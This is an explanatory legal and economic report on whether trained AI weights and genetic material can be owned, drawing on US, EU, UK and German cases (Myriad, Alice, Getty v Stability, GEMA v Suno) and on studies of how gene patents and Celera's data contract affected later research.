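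A later gene therapy case tested the protection for laboratory-made DNA. REGENXBIO sued Sarepta for infringing a patent on cells containing DNA spliced together from a virus and another species. In 2024, a trial judge held the claims ineligible because they merely combined "natural products" in a host cell, as quoted in White & Case's *Federal Circuit clarifies patent-eligibility under 35 U.S.C. § 101*. The Federal Circuit reversed in February 2026. According to Goodwin's *Federal Circuit Finds Claims Directed to Host Cells Patent Eligible* (2026), the court relied on *Myriad*'s reasoning about cDNA and rejected the comparison with *Funk Brothers*. The patent had expired in 2022, so only damages for past use were at stake (Crouch, *Parts vs. Whole*, 2026).

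### Medical tests and the two-step test

*Mayo Collaborative Services v. Prometheus Laboratories* (2012), which dealt with methods rather than molecules, has probably affected more kinds of invention than *Myriad*. Prometheus had rights to a method for adjusting the dose of thiopurine drugs, which doctors use for certain autoimmune diseases. The doctor gives the drug, measures a by-product in the patient's blood, and compares the level with two thresholds. The dose may be too weak if the level is below the lower threshold, or harmful if it is above the higher one.

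The Supreme Court unanimously held the claims invalid. The link between the by-product and the right dose was a law of nature, and doctors were already giving the drug and measuring its by-products. Telling them to take account of the link did not turn it into an invention.

In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), a case about financial software, the Court set out this reasoning as a two-step test. A judge first decides whether a claim is directed to a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea. If it is, the judge looks for other elements in the claim that, alone or in combination, amount to an inventive application. Adding routine steps or an instruction to use an ordinary computer is not enough.

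The result can be harsh on discoveries that are easy to apply. Sequenom developed a test that detects fetal abnormalities from the mother's blood, avoiding the risks of procedures such as amniocentesis. The Federal Circuit held the company's patent claims invalid under *Mayo*. According to IPWatchdog's *Tillis Signals Willingness to Tweak PERA Amid Gene Patenting Concerns* (2026), Judge Richard Linn agreed only because he felt bound by *Mayo*, though he thought the test was the kind of advance that patents should protect.

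### Cloned animals, Australia and Europe

In 2014 the Federal Circuit extended the product-of-nature rule to cloned animals in *In re Roslin Institute*. The Roslin Institute in Scotland had produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. It had a patent on the cloning method and wanted another on cloned cattle, sheep, pigs and goats. The court refused because Dolly was a genetic copy of an existing sheep and so not markedly different from any animal found in nature. Roslin argued that clones differ from their donors in appearance and in a small amount of DNA that comes from the egg, but it had not included these differences in its patent claims.

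Harvard's cancer-prone mouse had been eligible for a patent in the United States because it carried an added gene. Dolly was arguably the greater scientific achievement, but cloning was meant to produce an animal with no such genetic difference from the original.

Australia's highest court also ruled against Myriad, in *D'Arcy v Myriad Genetics* (2015). Most of the judges treated the claims as in substance about the information in the BRCA1 sequence, which Myriad had found rather than made. The claims covered cDNA as well as DNA taken from cells, and the court rejected them as a whole, going further than the American justices had.

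Europe kept the opposite rule in Directive 98/44/EC, under which isolating a gene can be enough for a patent if the application discloses an industrial use.

### The attempt to change the rule in Congress

Thomas had written that concerns about patent holders' investments were better directed to Congress. Senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, have since tried to replace the courts' exceptions with a short list in the statute. Their current bill, the *Patent Eligibility Restoration Act of 2025*, would remove the exceptions for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas but keep the tests for novelty, non-obviousness and description.

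Supporters say the bill would preserve *Myriad*, but its wording on genes is inconsistent. The opening findings, which explain the bill's purpose, would exclude an unmodified human gene from patenting even after someone has isolated it. The section that would become patent law excludes only "an unmodified human gene, as that gene exists in the human body". A gene no longer counts as unmodified once someone has "purified, enriched, or otherwise altered" it, or used it in a useful invention or discovery.

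Leonard told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this makes the exclusion meaningless, because every genetic test purifies and enriches DNA (*Statement of Debra Leonard, M.D., Ph.D*, 2026). Leonard is a pathologist and a past president of the Association for Molecular Pathology, the lead plaintiff against Myriad. A&O Shearman's *The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act* (2026) describes the bill as excluding isolated genes, but only the bill's findings exclude them.

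Supporters can point out that the drafters removed the word "isolated" from the rule for human genes but kept it in the rule for other natural materials. A court might infer that isolating a human gene is not enough to make it patentable. It would then have to distinguish isolation from purification, which Leonard says are essentially the same process. There is much less doubt about other species. Leonard (2026) notes in *Questions for the Record* that *Myriad* in effect covers more than human genes, but the bill would plainly allow patents on DNA isolated from a virus or a bacterium.

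The senators also heard conflicting evidence on whether the present law is workable. Andrei Iancu, a former head of the patent office, said that by 2021 all twelve judges then sitting on the Federal Circuit had publicly complained that the law was incoherent. John Lee, who represents a technology industry group, cited a study in which the Federal Circuit upheld 85.3 per cent of trial courts' eligibility decisions between 2012 and 2023. That suggests trial judges can usually predict what the appeals court will do, but it is weaker evidence that an inventor can predict it years earlier, before anyone has sued.

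The bill has moved slowly. An earlier version never left committee, according to National Law Review's *What is PERA and Why Should You Care?* (2026). The current one had its first hearing before the full Senate Judiciary Committee on July 14, 2026, where the chairman, Chuck Grassley, said members were still trying to understand it. Tillis asked Leonard to suggest better wording. *PERA* (Crane, 2026) still described the bill as a proposal on November 19. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, and Tillis is retiring.

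### Why past practice did not save the patents

The Supreme Court did not defer to the patent office's long practice of granting gene patents in Myriad's case, although it had given weight to the office's practice of granting ordinary patents on plants in a 2001 dispute over patented corn. Thomas, who wrote both opinions, explained that Congress had endorsed the office's view of plants in a later amendment but had never endorsed its view of genes. The federal government also disagreed with its own patent office, telling the Court that isolated DNA was not eligible for a patent.

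Myriad had applied for its BRCA1 patent in 1994, so most of the normal 20-year term had passed when the Court ruled in June 2013. For most of that time, the company could enforce claims that, on the Court's reading, it should never have received. An industry's settled practice is therefore weak evidence of the law until a court has tested it, and that applies to any customary view of who owns a trained model.

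The Court's distinction between finding information and making it is also harder to apply outside genetics. Judges could compare Myriad's DNA with the gene in the body, nucleotide by nucleotide, but a model's weights have no counterpart in nature.

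## Can trained weights be owned, and by whom?

A developer can own trained weights mainly as a trade secret, and only as long as it keeps them secret. No US court has squarely held that copyright covers weights, and a patent on the numbers themselves would almost certainly fail. The European Union has a special right in databases, but it applies poorly to weights and only EU-based makers can hold it. The people whose songs, pictures and writing went into training do not own the weights. But a court in Munich has twice found unlawful copies of songs or lyrics inside a model and ordered the developer to stop storing them in Germany.

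### Copyright without an author

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that US copyright requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture, naming his AI system as its only author. The judges pointed to parts of the Copyright Act that make sense only for people. For example, the term of protection usually depends on the author's lifespan, and a transfer needs a signature. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, 2026).

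Chambers applies this rule to weights and concludes that copyright is unlikely to cover them, because training generates them and no human writes them. But *Thaler* does not quite settle the matter. By the appeal, Thaler could no longer argue that he was the author because he had built and run the system. The judges also said that people can hold copyright in works they make with AI. A developer would name its engineers as the authors and argue that their choices shaped the weights.

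In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had produced the image, because he had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. This supports the argument that trained weights can have a human author, since engineers choose the training data, the architecture and the goal of the training, abandon runs that go badly, and decide when to stop.

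But Sarony could see the pose before he took the picture. Engineers who train the same network twice from different random starting values get two different sets of weights, and they cannot predict the numbers in either. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* accepts that high-level control of training might suffice for authorship, but doubts that the link between that control and the weights is close enough, since the outcome is often unpredictable and impossible to interpret. The U.S. Copyright Office took a similar view of image generators in January 2025, saying that prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author of the result.

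Developers can reply that copyright covers compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that nobody can read. But compiled software preserves the programmer's expression because a compiler translates text that the programmer wrote, and training has no such text to translate.

Even if a court accepted the engineers as authors, copyright might still not protect the weights, because it does not cover expression dictated by its technical function. Each weight is a value in a calculation, and an engineer has no expressive reason to prefer 0.031 to 0.032. Wolters Kluwer considers this a harder problem than authorship, and more evidence of human control would not solve it.

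The code that runs a model is ordinary software, so copyright can protect it. But copyright in the code gives the developer little control over the weights, because anyone who has the weights can write new code for the same architecture and load them into it.

The question still matters because even a very narrow copyright would be valuable. Courts sometimes grant "thin" protection, which prevents close copying but leaves others free to make something similar. That could be enough against model theft, since a thief normally copies the whole file exactly. An employer would own the copyright in its engineers' work for up to 120 years and could enforce it against people who had never agreed to a contract. As of mid-2026, according to Chambers, no US decision had squarely established such a right.

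### Patents on numbers and on training

*Digitech v. Electronics for Imaging* (2014) is the main obstacle to a patent on weights. Digitech had a patent on a "device profile", data describing how a camera or printer reproduces colour and spatial detail, which software can use to correct images. The Federal Circuit held that the profile was only information, not a process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter, so the Patent Act did not cover it. Chambers reads the decision as ruling out patents on bare weights.

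A drafter could instead claim a storage device that contains the weights. That claim would get past *Digitech*, because a storage device is a manufactured article. It would probably still fail the two-step *Alice* test, because storing numbers on an ordinary drive adds nothing inventive.

In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit also ruled against patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which television programmes each local station should show. Recentive argued that its models improved through repeated training and adjusted to new data. The court answered that machine learning always works that way, and that applying a known technique in a new field is not eligible for a patent. The Supreme Court refused to review the decision.

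The reasoning would defeat patents on many fine-tuned models. A hospital that fine-tunes a general model on its own scans may get a useful result, but it has usually applied a known method to new data.

An improvement in the training itself has a better chance. *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025) was an appeal within the patent office over a known weakness of neural networks, which tend to lose their skill at one task when developers train them on another. The inventors, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, estimated how much each weight mattered to the first task and then discouraged changes to the important ones. In a version the researchers published, the second round of training tries to minimise this quantity:

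error on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the first task, and Fᵢ is its importance to that task. Σ means adding up the result for every weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old skill. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights, with importance 200 and 2, each move by 0.1. The penalties are then 1 and 0.01, so training will tend to leave the first weight where it is and adjust the second.

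A panel led by the head of the patent office held that this was eligible for patenting because it improved how the model itself works. The panel told examiners not to dismiss AI inventions by describing them in very general terms. But it left a separate rejection for obviousness in place, so the ruling alone did not give the inventors a patent. The ruling binds examiners but not the Federal Circuit, which decided *Recentive*.

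A patent like this would cover a training method but might not cover the weights that the method produces. US law normally lets the holder of a method patent sue people who import the method's product. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), a dispute about a method of screening for drugs, the Federal Circuit limited that rule to physical goods, so Housey could not use it to stop Bayer from importing information that the method had produced abroad.

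A rival that used a patented training method overseas and sent the weights to the United States could rely on the same defence. A California trial judge later treated an electronic catalogue as a product, so the point is not settled. The patent holder would also have to find out how the rival trained its model, which is difficult when the rival keeps its methods secret.

### The European database right

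An EU directive of 1996 gives the maker of a database 15 years of protection against people who extract or reuse a substantial part of it. The right is based on investment and needs no human author, which removes the main obstacle in copyright law. To qualify, a weights file would have to count as a database, and the developer would have to show the kind of investment the directive requires. The United States has no equivalent right.

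The directive defines a database as a systematically arranged collection of independent materials that users can access individually. The EU's Court of Justice has explained that materials are independent if separating them does not destroy their value. In *Verlag Esterbauer* (2015), it applied this test generously to a topographic map from which a publisher had taken data to make maps for cyclists and skaters. The court considered the data's value to anyone interested in it, not just to a typical map user.

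Wolters Kluwer concludes from this case that weights could qualify, because some people value them. But those people value the whole file or a large working part of it. A single weight taken from a model is useless, unlike a path taken from a map, which still shows a cyclist where to go.

The investment test is a bigger problem. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the racing authority spent about £4 million a year on a database that included lists of the horses due to run. The Court of Justice held that money spent on finding and collecting existing material counts towards the database right, but money spent on creating new data does not. Developers spend most of a training budget on creating new data, namely the weights.

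Wolters Kluwer suggests two ways around this. One is to say that the weights are only numbers, which already existed, so training merely collects and organises them. But the same argument would make every newly created figure an existing one, which would erase the court's distinction. The other is to treat training as an investment in presenting the existing training data in a structured form. This is more plausible, but nobody can look up an item of training data in a weights file as they could in a database.

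Both arguments are also risky for the developer because they depend on saying that the weights hold information already in the training data. Songwriters and photographers need to prove something close to that when they sue.

If a court did recognise the EU database right in trained weights, the right would cover fine-tuned models that keep a substantial part of the original weights, and it would bind people who had never accepted a licence. Only developers based in the EU could hold it, unless the EU extended it to makers from abroad. A developer might also get a new 15-year term by substantially retraining the model, since the Database Directive renews protection after a substantial new investment.

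### Why trade secrecy fits, and what ends it

Trade secret law avoids most of these difficulties because protection doesn't depend on who wrote or invented the information. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act covers any technical information that is valuable because it is secret. Weights easily qualify, since a rival with a copy could save most of the cost of training.

Secrecy also suits closed models, because their customers never receive the weights. Seed companies protect hybrid corn in a similar way, by selling farmers the hybrid seed and keeping the two inbred parent lines.

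In *Pioneer Hi-Bred v. Holden Foundation Seeds* (1994), a federal appeals court accepted that the genetic make-up of a parent line could be a trade secret. It upheld an award of about $46.7 million against a competitor that had used Pioneer's line in its breeding. Pioneer did not have to show that the line was patentable. The case is probably a closer precedent for closed models than *Chakrabarty*, because the court protected living material that the company had kept to itself.

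The holder need only take reasonable steps to keep the secret, so a theft does not by itself end the protection. Chambers lists measures for AI companies, including encryption, tiered access, monitoring for attempts to extract the model, and rules for staff who join or leave. A developer that let every employee copy the weights to a laptop would have a weaker claim.

A developer that releases open weights gives up trade secret protection for them, though it can still keep its training data and methods confidential. A leak can also end that protection. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. The person who leaks a secret remains liable, but once the file has spread widely, the developer may have little left to enforce against others.

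A California appeals court reached that kind of result in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004). It refused to stop a man from posting a program for unlocking DVDs because the program was already all over the internet. A patent would have survived such wide distribution. If someone had stolen Chakrabarty's bacteria and given them to other laboratories, General Electric could still have enforced its patent against all of them.

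Trade secret law allows independent development, which threatens weights less directly than it threatens a recipe. Training starts from random values, so a rival working alone will almost never arrive at the same weights. But the rival may still build a model that does the same work, and the first developer's secret will then be worth much less even though nobody has discovered it.

Whoever lawfully controls the secret owns it, and that is not always the company that trained the original model. A business that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the changed weights secret and sue an employee who takes them, even though the original model is public. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, the developer usually keeps the weights, so the parties have to settle in their contract who may use the tuned version.

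### How far the biotechnology rulings help

Weights have no counterpart in nature, so they would easily pass the test that Chakrabarty's bacterium passed. Passing that test doesn't help against the rule on abstract ideas, which applies even to things people made. The Supreme Court held that the calculation in *Flook* and the financial scheme in *Alice* were unpatentable, though people had devised both.

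The analogy with engineered organisms matters only if a court first treats weights as part of a physical invention rather than as information. A developer could argue that weights change what a computer can do, much as plasmids changed what Chakrabarty's bacterium could do. The Federal Circuit accepted a similar argument in *In re Alappat* (1994), holding that new programming can turn a general-purpose computer into a new machine. *Alice* undermined most of that reasoning by holding that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it eligible for a patent.

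The court would also have to hold that human ingenuity weighs against finding a claim abstract, just as it weighs against finding a claimed thing natural. That would change the law, and only the Supreme Court or Congress could reliably make that change. The bill from Senators Tillis and Coons would remove the exception for abstract ideas, but it would keep the list of patentable categories, so the objection to bare data in *Digitech* would probably survive.

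Developers who want to patent trained weights and those who oppose them could each cite part of *Myriad*. Justice Thomas focused on the information in isolated DNA rather than on the molecule, and a judge who treated a drive holding weights the same way would see only numbers. But he allowed patents on cDNA because a technician had made something new, even though nature had supplied the instructions. The cDNA ruling helps developers less, because cDNA, unlike weights, is a chemical and clearly counts as a composition of matter.

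Even an eligible patent on weights might be worth little. If the patent claim listed the exact numbers, a rival could rearrange them without changing what the model does. The units within a layer can go in any order as long as their connections move with them. A layer of only ten units has this many possible orders:

10! = 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800.

Someone can reshuffle a model's weights in ways that change the list of numbers but not the outputs. Justice Thomas noticed the same weakness in Myriad's position, since a rival might have avoided its claims on the gene by adding one pair of nucleotides. A court might treat a reshuffled model as equivalent to the original, but it would find this harder with a fine-tuned one.

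A broader patent claim, covering any weights that achieve a certain result, would fail for a different reason. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), Amgen claimed every antibody that blocked a particular protein in a particular way. It had given the sequences of 26, but the claims might have covered millions. The Supreme Court held the claims invalid because Amgen had not explained to scientists how to make the whole class. Frankfurter had made much the same objection in 1948 to the patent on mixed bacteria.

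The biotechnology rulings help even less with copyright. Chakrabarty counted as the bacterium's inventor under patent law, although he had not designed most of its chemistry, because inventorship depends on who conceived the invention. Copyright depends instead on who determined the expression, and the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that hard work and expense cannot replace originality.

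### A patient's cells and a songwriter's songs

The people who supply the raw material may also claim a share. The best-known biotechnology case on this is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1990. John Moore had his spleen removed at the university's Los Angeles hospital in 1976 to treat leukaemia. His doctor, David Golde, used some of its cells to develop a cell line, a population of cells that keeps reproducing in the laboratory. For years Golde had Moore travel from Seattle to give more samples, without telling him about the research or its commercial value. The university patented the cell line in 1984, and a company agreed to give Golde shares and to pay him and the university at least $330,000.

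The court rejected Moore's claim that the defendants had taken his property, partly because the patented cell line was different from the cells in his body. It cited *Chakrabarty* for the point that patent law rewards human ingenuity, not the discovery of raw materials. The judges also feared that a property claim would expose later researchers to lawsuits over samples they had received in good faith. But they allowed Moore to sue Golde for failing to disclose his research and financial interests before asking for consent.

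Justice Stanley Mosk, who dissented, thought the consent claim would rarely help patients. A patient would have to show that a reasonable person would have refused the treatment if the doctor had been honest, which is difficult when the treatment is medically necessary. The patient could also bring the claim against the doctor but not against the companies that later profited from the cells.

By the reasoning in *Moore*, people whose work goes into training would have no share in the weights but might have a claim about how the developer obtained that work. The first large American settlement fits this pattern. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California held that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission, but that downloading pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library was not.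 The company settled for about $1.5 billion, an amount that Chambers reports was upheld at a hearing in July 2026. The authors received money for how Anthropic had obtained the books, but no share in the model.

Songwriters and authors have one advantage over Moore. They keep their copyright after someone copies their work, whereas the California court would not say that Moore still owned his cells after the operation. If the weights themselves contain a copy of a work, its songwriter or author may be able to stop the developer from using them.

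### Do weights contain copies?

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, in its case against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that two of OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in a form that users could reproduce. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI's appeal is pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

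The same chamber explained its reasoning at greater length on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. Suno had trained its model on millions of recordings and had obtained the disputed songs by bypassing YouTube's download protection. GEMA's staff and lawyers prompted Suno with the lyrics, title and general style of six songs, without describing the melody. They used between 4 and 176 identical prompts for each song, 338 in total. The judges listened to the results and compared the scores. The version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" had the same tempo and key as the original and a nearly identical melody in the chorus.

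Suno's generator produces two recordings for each prompt, so 338 prompts would have given GEMA up to 676 recordings, from which it submitted one per song. Choosing the best match is not a serious flaw, because a melody is very unlikely to follow the original through several sections by luck, and the same lyrics could fit many other tunes. The selection doesn't show how often an ordinary user would get such a result, but Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that this didn't matter, even if only one prompt in 176 succeeded.

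Suno argued that weights record statistical patterns and that nobody can perceive a song by looking at them. It also said that the model was too small to store its training data. The judges replied that GEMA had to prove only that the model contained six songs, not all of its training data. German law treats a work as copied if someone has fixed it in a physical form that lets people perceive it, directly or through a device. An MP3 file is a copy even though it discards part of the sound, and some image files scatter a picture's information throughout the file. The court thought that weights on a server could hold a song in a comparable way, with the music generator as the device that plays it.

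The court refused to appoint an expert on whether the model stored the songs because it considered the outputs sufficient evidence and the rest a question of law. The answer depends heavily on how a neural network retains information, so the refusal may be one of the more vulnerable parts of the judgment.

Suno also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying works to analyse them automatically for patterns. Munich Regional Court I accepted that the exception can cover copies made while a developer prepares its training data, but held that it does not cover copies that remain in the finished model, because those serve no further analysis. The judges added that the exception does not cover training on songs if developers cannot yet prevent the model from memorising them.

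The order forbids Suno to store the six songs as parameters in Germany or to offer them to the public there through its service, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also covers copying for training in the United States. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* notes that the judges applied US copyright law directly and rejected the fair use defense, a finding that does not bind American courts. GEMA's law firm, Raue (2026), said on the day of the ruling that the decision was not yet final.

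The High Court in London had reached a different result on November 4, 2025, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. During the trial, Getty, which licenses photographs, dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It then relied on a rule against importing or distributing an "infringing copy" and argued that the weights of Stability's image generator were such a copy because making them had involved copying Getty's pictures.

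Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy need not be a physical object, so a file in cloud storage could qualify. But she held that it must contain a copy of the work at some point, even if briefly. In an earlier case, a memory chip had been an infringing copy for the fraction of a second in which it held part of a computer game. According to the judgment published by The National Archives, Stability's weights never held any of Getty's pictures and were only the product of patterns learned in training.

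The London and Munich rulings conflict less than their results suggest. In London, both sides agreed that the weights did not store the pictures, so the judge did not have to decide whether a model can memorise one. In Munich, memorisation was the central dispute, and the court found that the songs could be recovered from the model. Both courts distinguish learning patterns from keeping a copy. A British claimant who could prove that a model had memorised a particular picture might still win under Smith's test, although Smith might demand stronger proof than the German judges did.

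Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that a thing can be an infringing copy without ever having contained a copy. Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*, quotes the judge as saying that the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* said the case would go before the Court of Appeal the year after the High Court's ruling.

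If Getty won that appeal, developers that release open weights would face a greater risk of liability than those that keep them closed. Smith found that people in the United Kingdom had downloaded Stability's models many times, perhaps millions of times, and that each download would count as an import if the weights were an infringing copy. Customers who used the same models through Stability's website imported nothing, because the weights stayed on servers abroad.

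## Did property rights slow later research?

Property rights slowed later research on human genes and engineered mice when owners restricted access to the data or animals that researchers needed. Patents on genes whose sequences were already public had little effect on average. The best evidence comes from three economic studies that compared similar genes or mice under different rules. They tested a warning from the late 1990s that biomedical research was acquiring too many owners.

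### The anticommons argument

The legal scholars Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned in *Science* in 1998 that patents on gene fragments and laboratory tools could create an anticommons for drug developers. In an anticommons, so many owners can each block the use of a resource that people use it too little. This is the opposite of the problem with a shared pasture, which people tend to overuse because nobody can keep others off it.

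Suppose a project needs licences from ten owners, and each will agree to acceptable terms with probability 0.95. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or about 60 per cent.

With thirty owners, it is:

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21, or about 21 per cent.

A project that needs thirty licences would therefore fail about four times in five, even though each owner nearly always agrees. For the project to have a 95 per cent chance of success, each owner would have to agree with a probability of about 0.998.

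In practice, patent owners' decisions affect one another. Owners can pool their patents and offer a single licence, which removes most of the problem. But an owner who knows that the other 29 have agreed can demand more, because the project now needs only that owner's consent.

The argument depends heavily on how many licences a project needs. Heller and Eisenberg pointed to more than 100 US patents whose claims mentioned the adrenergic receptor, a type of protein that responds to adrenaline. Two critics replied that a developer might need only a few of them, as *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2015) recounts. But John Doll, who ran biotechnology examination at the US patent office, wrote that a patent on a gene covers every use of it, including uses the patent doesn't mention. Courts heard too few cases on gene patents to settle the point.

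Some scholars expected patents to help later research. Edmund Kitch argued in 1977 that the owner of a basic discovery can coordinate the work that follows and has a reason to invest in it. In theory, patents could either help or slow later research, so evidence is needed to settle the question.

### What scientists reported

John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen interviewed 70 people at companies and universities for the National Academies' *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy* (2003) and found less obstruction than Heller and Eisenberg had feared. Walsh, Cohen and Charlene Cho then surveyed 414 biomedical researchers at universities, government laboratories and non-profit institutions.

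Only 5 per cent of these scientists regularly checked whether someone had patented knowledge they were using, although a federal appeals court had made clear in 2002 that universities have no general exemption for research. Of the 381 who answered a question about using patented knowledge, 32 thought they had recently done so. Four of them had changed their approach and five had delayed an experiment by more than a month, but none had abandoned a line of research.

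Physical materials, such as cell lines and animals, caused more trouble. About 19 per cent of the scientists said another laboratory had refused their latest request. Each year, about one in 14 abandoned a project because other academics had not sent something they needed. Among genomics researchers, the refusal rate was 18 per cent, up from about 10 per cent in an earlier survey covering 1997 to 1999. Suppliers reported about half as many refusals as requesters did, so the true rate is probably in between.

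A patent on the material made no significant difference to whether the scientist who requested it received it. Refusals were more common when many laboratories competed in the same area and when the scientist being asked had business interests. In The Scientist's *Tying Up Science*, Walsh said that "the problem is not patents per se", but a mix of scientific competition, the wish to publish first and commercial interests.

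A scientist can often repeat a patented method after reading about it, and the patent holder may never find out, but nobody can experiment on a mouse that its owner refuses to send. Patents may still slow research indirectly, because universities that hope to profit from discoveries have a reason to insist on a material transfer agreement before sharing samples. In the survey, negotiating such an agreement delayed the research by more than a month in 8 per cent of requests.

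The survey could not count projects that nobody started, and only 40 per cent of the scientists approached took part. It also covered academic research rather than medical testing, where laboratories sell a service and patent holders are more likely to object, as Myriad did. Economists have since compared genes that differed in who controlled them, to try to measure how much research never happened.

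### Celera's contract

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and from 1996 required its laboratories to post new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera, a company led by the scientist Craig Venter, set out in 1998 to sequence the genome faster. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued until 2003 and sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

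Celera applied for patents on its sequences but obtained few, probably because it could not yet say what most of the genes did. It used a contract to protect the data instead. Anyone who agreed not to redistribute the data could view it on Celera's website or order it on a free disc. Academics could use it for non-commercial research and publish their results. Companies had to negotiate a licence for commercial use.

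Smaglik (2000) reported that the planned terms would let publicly funded scientists download up to one million DNA letters without signing a material transfer agreement. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data*, the limit for free academic access was one million letters a week. The whole genome has about 2.9 billion, so downloading all of it at that rate would have taken about 56 years:

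2,900,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2,900 weeks.

Larger users paid Celera for access to its data. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, cites reported prices of $5 million to $15 million a year for drug companies, and $7,500 to $15,000 for each university or non-profit laboratory. Celera also kept its data out of GenBank, where biologists usually look for sequences. Russo, in *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*, called this the most odious restriction.

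Celera had no US database right, and copyright does not cover facts such as the order of nucleotides, so its right was a contract, backed by its control of the only copy. Celera could not stop the Human Genome Project from sequencing the same genes and giving the results away. Its control of each gene ended when that happened, in 2002 or 2003. Drug companies knew it would happen but paid Celera anyway because, according to Venter, "they didn't want to wait for it".

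Williams used this short period to measure the effect on later research. She compared 1,682 genes that Celera sequenced first with 2,851 that became public in 2001, and followed both groups to 2009. The last column shows the reduction as a share of the average for all genes, after adjusting for how much scientists had published about each gene by 2000.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Estimated reduction |
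|---|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 15% |
| Some known link to a trait or disease | 40.1% | 56.3% | 35% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 21% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 23% |

The adjustment matters because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so the genes left for Celera tended to be less interesting. Adjusting for earlier publications cuts the gap in later publications by more than half. Williams puts the overall reduction at 20 to 30 per cent.

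She also ran two tests that avoid comparing Celera's genes with genes sequenced by others. In one, she followed each gene over time and found that publications about it rose once it left Celera's control. In the other, she compared 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with 635 that became public in 2003. Scientists had published similar amounts about both groups before 2001, so the main difference was that the second group spent an extra year under Celera's contract.

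The two groups of genes soon had similar numbers of publications each year, but for most of the following years scientists still knew less about the genes released in 2003. The data fit a permanent loss of one year's research. A short restriction can therefore have a lasting effect, because scientists do not necessarily catch up on the work they missed.

Academics had free access for non-commercial work, but uncertainty about the terms may still have hindered their research. One scientist told Williams that she did not know whether the ban on redistribution stopped her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Many biologists also hoped to commercialise their work and could not be sure where academic use ended. To negotiate a licence, companies had to reveal their ideas to Celera, which was developing its own genetic products and might copy them.

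The study cannot show that Celera left science worse off overall. Competition from Celera may have sped up the public project, which was originally due to finish in 2005. Some scientists may also have moved to other genes instead of doing less research, in which case Williams's figures overstate the total loss.

### Patents on published genes

Sampat and Williams then studied gene patents and found much smaller effects. A simple comparison of patented genes with others would have misled them, because companies tend to patent the most promising genes. Scientists were already publishing more about these genes long before anyone patented them. Diagnostic tests used 13.6 per cent of patented genes and 6.2 per cent of the others, but this difference alone does not show that patents encourage research.

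To avoid this problem, the researchers compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They used 1,545 applications filed on or after November 29, 2000, when the US patent office began publishing most applications whether or not it later granted them. The applications covered 15,524 genes, 4,858 of which were patented. Before 2001, the patented and unpatented genes had similar numbers of publications and clinical trials.

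They remained similar afterwards. The estimates rule out a rise or fall of more than about 2 per cent in publications or clinical trials. For diagnostic tests, the best estimate is a fall of 0.9 percentage points from an average of about 12 per cent. The fall could be as large as 2 points, a loss of about one test in six.

Sampat and Williams checked the result using differences between patent examiners. Some examiners grant patents much more readily than others, and the office assigns applications within each specialist group almost at random, so an application may succeed partly because it reached a lenient examiner. By comparing the genes that lenient and strict examiners handled, the researchers could estimate the effect of a patent without assuming that successful applications resembled unsuccessful ones.

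They measured examiners' leniency using 14,476 patent applications involving DNA. An examiner whose grant rate was 10 percentage points higher than colleagues' was about 9 points more likely to grant a given application. The results again suggested small effects on publications and trials, and ruled out falls of more than 9 per cent. The estimates for diagnostic tests were much less precise, and even a fall of 40 per cent remained possible.

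The evidence is therefore weakest for diagnostic tests, which caused most of the trouble in *Myriad*. An average across thousands of genes can also hide serious harm from patents on a few of them. The study gives little support to the Supreme Court's general fear that gene patents would inhibit innovation, but it doesn't show that Myriad's patents were harmless.

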